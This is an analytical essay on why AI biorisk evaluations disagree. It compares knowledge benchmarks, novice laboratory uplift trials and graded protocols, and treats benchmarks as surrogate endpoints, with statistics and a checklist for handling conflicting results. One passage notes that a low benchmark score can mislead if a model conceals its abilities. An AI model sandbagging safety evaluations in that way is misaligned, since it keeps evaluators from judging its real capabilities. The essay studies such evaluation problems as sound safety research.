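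Testing convergence, though, requires precise measurements, which descriptions can't replace. Notes about imaginary red buttons may explain why a model failed to help, but like the experts' written verdicts on GPT-5.5, they can't be correlated with benchmark scores. Small descriptive pilots are therefore useful for designing a trial but poorly suited to filling a cell of the matrix.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose using a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those moments into benchmark questions for testing any new model. This would be much cheaper than running a trial for every release. But a benchmark built from one trial's results will almost inevitably agree with that trial, so researchers would have to check it against a second trial with different participants and models.

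### Trials with newer models

The models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old. Joe Torres, who led the study, said their answers "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders attribute part of the low uplift to incorrect advice. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

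This prediction is plausible, but better advice may not lead to more successful experiments. No results from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seem to be public yet.

The most useful follow-up trial would compare three groups: one with a 2026 model, one with a mid-2025 model and one with only the internet. If the newer model scored higher on benchmarks and helped people more, that would be the first direct laboratory evidence that benchmarks and trials rank models alike. The evidence would be weak because it would cover only two models, and the trial would be expensive. If the newer model raised success at cell culture from 69% to 80%, the researchers would need about 240 people in each AI group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

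## What disagreement implies about which method is wrong

When two methods of measuring a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to consider three explanations: neither method is adequate, one of the two does not really measure the trait, or the trait is not "a functional unity" and people's responses depend on the particular features of each test. They add that such disagreement may lead researchers to rethink the concept rather than abandon a test.

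Two uplift trials using largely the same mid-2025 AI models gave very different results for DNA assembly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants designing DNA fragments on a computer averaged 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 12 of 77 novices with AI completed the laboratory cloning task, compared with 14 of 76 without it.

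Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the design and laboratory results. The design task showed a gain of 61 points. Only about 15 people did it, but even if every score was either 0 or 1, which would give the most scatter, the 95% interval is roughly 20 to 100 points. The laboratory difference is −3 points, with an interval from about −15 to +9.

Campbell and Fiske gave three explanations for low correlations. Two effects on one skill don't make a correlation, but the explanations still apply. Either the design task or the laboratory trial could be a poor test of DNA assembly, both could be, or "DNA assembly" could be a name for several different skills.

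### Why two methods aren't enough

Let *a* be the correlation between a knowledge test and the skill it is meant to measure, and *b* the correlation between a laboratory trial and the same skill. If the two methods have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at:

*r* = *a* × *b*

An observed correlation of 0.30 could come from an excellent knowledge test and a poor trial (0.95 × 0.32), a poor knowledge test and an excellent trial, or two mediocre methods (0.55 × 0.55). More data from the same two methods would not show which explanation is right.

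A third method, such as graded protocols, gives three correlations for three unknowns. These correlations are invented:

| Pair of methods | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Knowledge test with laboratory trial | 0.30 |
| Knowledge test with graded protocols | 0.60 |
| Laboratory trial with graded protocols | 0.24 |

*a*² is the product of the knowledge test's two correlations divided by the remaining correlation: 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.24 = 0.75, so *a* is 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.69 for the graded protocols and 0.35 for the laboratory trial, so the trial appears to be the weak method.

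But knowledge tests and graded protocols are both written, and a shared format can raise a correlation, as it did among the AI benchmarks. If the format contributes 0.30 of their 0.60 correlation, the estimates become 0.61 for the knowledge test and 0.49 for each of the others. The trial is then no worse than the graded protocols. The three correlations can't show which set of estimates is right, because both fit perfectly.

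Testing a second skill can show whether two methods agree because they share a fault. If writing ability inflates the agreement between knowledge tests and graded protocols, then a knowledge test of cell culture will also agree with graded protocols for DNA assembly more closely than the overlap between the two skills would explain. Because methods can share a fault, a majority vote among them is unsafe. Benchmarks are much cheaper than laboratory trials, so there would be more of them, and they would win nearly every vote even if they were all wrong for the same reason.

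Scores on tests of other skills can also help identify what a faulty test measures. Campbell and Fiske suggest looking for high correlations between the faulty test and tests of different traits that use different methods. For example, the fragment-design task required Python, so its scores might correlate more strongly with scores on programming tests than with scores on other tests of DNA design.

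Low correlations between two tests can mean either that both tests are bad or that they measure different parts of what was assumed to be one skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need at least two tests of each suspected part. If design and bench work are separate skills, two tests of design should correlate with each other, and so should two tests of bench work. Bad tests would probably not correlate with any of the others.

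### Laboratory results as the standard

Some researchers would settle a disagreement by deciding in advance which method has priority. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model itself, laboratory uplift trials, and actual attacks or near misses. Even after an attack, investigators might struggle to prove that AI had been decisive.

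The best argument for treating laboratory results as the criterion is that they require the fewest assumptions. An evaluator who has only a model's written answer must assume that a novice would understand it, choose the right materials and carry it out correctly, while one with laboratory results can see whether novices did.

SecureBio still sees a large role for benchmarks, which it compares to test-tube studies in drug development. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. Researchers might manage one such trial a year, but not one for every new model.

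Like the Los Alamos pilot's researchers, SecureBio therefore wants to use trials to find cheap tests for later models. It calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after correlates of protection, the easily measured immune markers that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Evaluators would look for benchmark tasks that reveal the same strengths and mistakes the AI showed in a trial.

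Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical version of this idea:

*U* ~ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

Here *U* is the uplift ratio (performance with AI divided by performance without it), each *B* is a benchmark score, and each *β* is that score's weight. Developers would use the formula to forecast a new model's uplift and run a human trial as a spot check or when the forecast passed a set threshold.

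Very little data is available for estimating the weights. Vaccaro and colleagues list three ratios from one set of Anthropic trials, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons: 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only three models and eight benchmarks, infinitely many combinations of weights would fit these ratios perfectly. The trials also scored written plans, so the formula would predict those scores and not laboratory success.

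### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Medicine has used substitutes of this kind for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as a stroke. Researchers use one when measuring the real outcome would take too long or require too many patients.

A surrogate can predict an outcome even if improving the surrogate doesn't improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Similarly, novices who design better fragments might also be better at cloning, but a model that improves their designs might not improve their cloning.

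In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter standard, which researchers usually state as four conditions. This is how fragment design does as a surrogate for success at laboratory cloning:

| Condition | Evidence from DNA assembly |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Yes: AI raised design scores from 0.167 to 0.778 |
| The treatment affects the real outcome | Not shown: 15.6% succeeded with AI and 18.4% without it |
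| The surrogate predicts the real outcome | Unknown, because the two trials had different participants |
| The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | Unknown, and unlikely, because AI could also help people choose materials or understand a failed attempt |

The last condition is so demanding that few surrogates meet it. Medical researchers now often ask instead whether, across many trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For biorisk, that would mean comparing gains across many models. Germany's health-technology institute, IQWiG, considers a surrogate valid only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome is at least 0.85. Even with an observed correlation of 0.95, researchers would need about 15 trials to meet that standard. Each trial would also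 need to be much larger than Active Site's to keep random error low enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues set a much lower bar for proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, but they give two different figures for it. Their main text gives the example of a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which requires a correlation above 0.5. Their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variation.

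A proxy whose scores have a correlation of 0.25 or 0.5 with true uplift would be a weak way to find the most dangerous models. If proxy scores and true uplift both follow bell curves, the 10% of models with the highest proxy scores would include only about 19% of the models in the top 10% for uplift at a correlation of 0.25, and about 32% at 0.5.

A surrogate that works for one class of drugs may also fail for another. A benchmark calibrated on 2025 chatbots might not work for models that control laboratory equipment or models trained on similar questions. SecureBio warns that companies could even suppress scores on tests of dangerous capabilities while the capabilities continued to grow. Finding correlates of uplift is a sensible research goal, but no biology benchmark has yet been shown to qualify as a surrogate endpoint.

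### No validated method

Others would object that nobody has validated laboratory trials either, so a laboratory result can't prove a benchmark wrong. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that such trials may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple, or if the organizers provide facilities that an attacker would have to build. They may also underestimate it if they are shorter than a real attempt or if the participants are less determined than an attacker.

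The cloning task could have had both kinds of error. The organizers supplied ready-made DNA fragments and returned sequencing results within 24 hours, which made the work easier than it would be outside the trial, but participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study the subject outside their sessions. SecureBio, which ranks trials above benchmarks, accepts that people might take a null result to mean there is no risk when they should conclude that the trial's design could not detect it.

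Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, that the field's methods are immature. They reviewed published studies and found that many were speculative, small or unclear about their methods. Studies of language models had concentrated on access to information and planning, only an early part of the chain from harmful intention to release. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with the later stages. Active Site's trial has since tested some of those stages.

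This position is a useful reminder that a laboratory trial is itself a proxy for what an attacker could do. But if the methods are too immature to justify alarm, they are also too immature to justify reassurance. Peppin and colleagues nevertheless say the literature suggests that current models pose no immediate risk, partly because small studies found no significant uplift. (Several of the authors work for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral.)

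Unvalidated evidence still varies in strength. A randomized trial with 153 people and blinded assessment is much better evidence about bench work than a multiple-choice test, even if nobody knows how well the trial predicts a real attack.

### Different methods, different abilities

The results would not conflict if the methods measured different things: a model's knowledge, what a user can get from the model, and what succeeds in the laboratory. For DNA assembly, there is evidence on all three. Models working alone scored 0.70 to 1.00 on the fragment-design task and people using AI averaged 0.778, so users seem to have gotten most of the benefit of the models' design ability. But AI didn't lead to more successful laboratory experiments.

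At least some of the novices' problems in the laboratory trial arose before they began the lab work, so poor technique doesn't fully explain them. In the chat logs, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at similar rates.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Benchmark questions, by contrast, come from experts who use the right technical terms. The computer-based trial offers some support for this explanation, because its novices were badly overconfident. Those who said they were 100% sure of an answer scored only about 0.45 on average with AI and 0.35 without it. A confident mistake can waste days in a laboratory, whereas on a computer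 task it makes only one answer wrong.

It is still strange that similar models helped so much with one DNA task and gave such poor advice on another. This may be because everyone who did the design task could program in Python, so they could ask a model for code and run it. That is more reliable than having the model write out a long sequence from memory. Many of the laboratory participants probably couldn't do this. Neither paper tests this explanation.

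This position can be used to explain away any disagreement. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that, strictly, two sets of measuring operations define two concepts. If evaluators followed that rule, no test could contradict another, because each would measure its own concept. Campbell and Fiske rejected this rule for the psychology of their day and asked for some convergence between different methods, though not complete agreement. Anyone who says that "what a user can get from a model" is a separate ability should therefore be able to measure it in two different ways and get similar results.

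### Constructs formed from parts

Low correlations between measures don't always mean that one of them is bad. Psychologists distinguish traits that cause test scores from constructs that consist of their parts. Arithmetic skill is the first kind, so people who have it should do well on both addition and subtraction. A household's socioeconomic status is usually a combination of income, education and occupation. Some well-educated people earn little, but that doesn't make either income or education a bad measure of status.

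A model's overall ability to help with a biological attack probably combines several separate abilities. An attacker would have to succeed at several stages, and a model that helps with one may not help with another. Evaluators should therefore not expect tests of acquisition planning and cell culture to correlate strongly. Nor should they drop one test because it disagrees with the other, since that would change what the overall assessment measures.

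Parts can also make two accurate trials look inconsistent. Imagine a project with five independent stages. Novices have a 20% chance of succeeding at design and a 50% chance at each of the other four. AI raises the chance at design to 80% and has no other effect:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success at design | 20% | 80% |
| Success at the whole project | 1.25% | 5% |

A trial of design alone would need about a dozen people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while a trial of the whole project would need about 330. A smaller trial of the whole project would probably show no significant uplift, and people might conclude that the design trial was misleading, even though both trials had measured the same benefit.

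For a construct of this kind, evaluators must show that each part has a valid test and that no important part is missing. They also need a measure of the whole to decide how to combine the parts. Averaging the scores would be wrong for this project, as it is for a protocol in which every step has to work.

### Separating the explanations for DNA assembly

DNA assembly has several possible explanations, and most of them predict something that researchers could check:

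| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The two tasks require different skills | On a computer, AI helps people design fragments but not choose among the laboratory trial's ready-made ones |
| The participants differed | In the laboratory, AI helps people who can program but not people who can't |
| The models gave wrong information | Participants succeed more often when researchers correct the models' sequences and reagents |
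| Novices couldn't spot the errors | Trained biologists who see the same advice reject the wrong parts |
| Bench skill was the main obstacle | Participants who receive a complete, correct plan fail about as often as everyone else |
| The trial was too short | The AI group pulls ahead when participants have more time |
| The design score mostly reflects programming | It correlates more strongly with programming tests than with other tests of DNA design |

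The best-supported explanation is that the tasks were different. The laboratory participants received the sequences of 17 ready-made fragments and two target constructs, so they had to select fragments rather than design them. If success in the laboratory had depended mainly on the skill that the computer task measured, AI should have multiplied the success rate by as much as 4.7 (0.778/0.167). The laboratory ratio was 0.85, and the upper bound of its interval was 1.69.

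The chat logs also support the view that the models gave wrong information, but they don't show how many failures this caused. A good way to find out would be to add a group that received a correct plan. If correct information raised success from 17% to 40%, about 57 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If success stayed near 17%, bench skill would be the more likely obstacle.

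A lack of time may also have contributed, because the AI group fell behind only at the last step of cloning. The intermediate milestone required one construct with few errors, while full success required two error-free constructs.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Evaluators often have to act before they can explain a disagreement. SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cost far more than wrongly flagging a safe one. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of missing a real danger, extra safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above:

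*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards should stay in place unless the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1/51, or about 2%. A reassuring result therefore has to be very strong evidence to justify removing them.

Suppose that, after seeing a model's high benchmark scores, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that it doubles a novice's odds of success. They then run a trial like Active Site's, which has a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If the result isn't significant, the probability falls only to 7%, still above their 2% threshold. The same result from a larger trial with a 95% chance of detecting the effect, the minimum that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would reduce it to 0.6%.

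How reassuring a trial is also depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters. Active Site's trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in its primary outcome. It is therefore good evidence against an increase that large for the models and participants it tested, but not against a doubling.

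A low benchmark score can be reassuring even when benchmark scores correlate weakly with uplift. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and a benchmark gives high scores to 60 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. The correlation between a high score and danger is only 0.27, but every model with a low score is safe. Epoch AI and SecureBio both value benchmarks for the reassurance a low score gives, and both consider a high score ambiguous. A low score can still mislead if the evaluators used poor prompts, denied the model tools that an attacker would have, or failed to notice that it was concealing its abilities.

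False alarms are also a problem. If a company added restrictions whenever any one of ten independent tests gave a warning, and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, it would restrict about 40% of safe models. That may be acceptable if the restriction is a filter on a few hazardous topics, but much less so if it bars biologists from using the model at all.

### A procedure for handling disagreement

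These checks start with the explanations that are most common and easiest to test. Meanwhile, the evaluators should keep any safeguards that the more worrying result would justify, taking into account the drawbacks described above.

1. Check reliability. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.5 for the same model in a later report, both for drafting acquisition plans. If one method can vary that much, a similar gap between two methods needs no special explanation. The evaluators should repeat the noisier measurement, or correct for its error, before going further.

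2. Check for floors and ceilings. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic had set one danger threshold at five times the internet group's score, which was 25%. A group with AI would have needed 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%. When nearly everyone passes or fails, a milestone or partial score may be more informative.

3. Compare the content of the tasks. The evaluators should list the steps in each task and compare results only for the steps they share. The DNA assembly comparison fails this check, so the results so far give no reason to call either method invalid.

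4. Compare the conditions. The two groups of participants may have had different training, model versions, safeguards, software or time. In the laboratory trial, frequent sequencing results gave both groups a way to find their mistakes, which could have reduced the advantage of having AI. Where possible, the evaluators should rerun one method under the other's conditions.

5. Look for shared formats and graders, especially among the methods that agree. Two written tests that contradict a laboratory trial may amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Measuring a second skill with the same methods would help to tell.

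6. Call a method invalid only if the disagreement survives all of these checks and an independent third method also contradicts it. The verdict should name the skill that the method fails to measure. A fragment-design test that says nothing about cloning at the bench could still be a good test of design.
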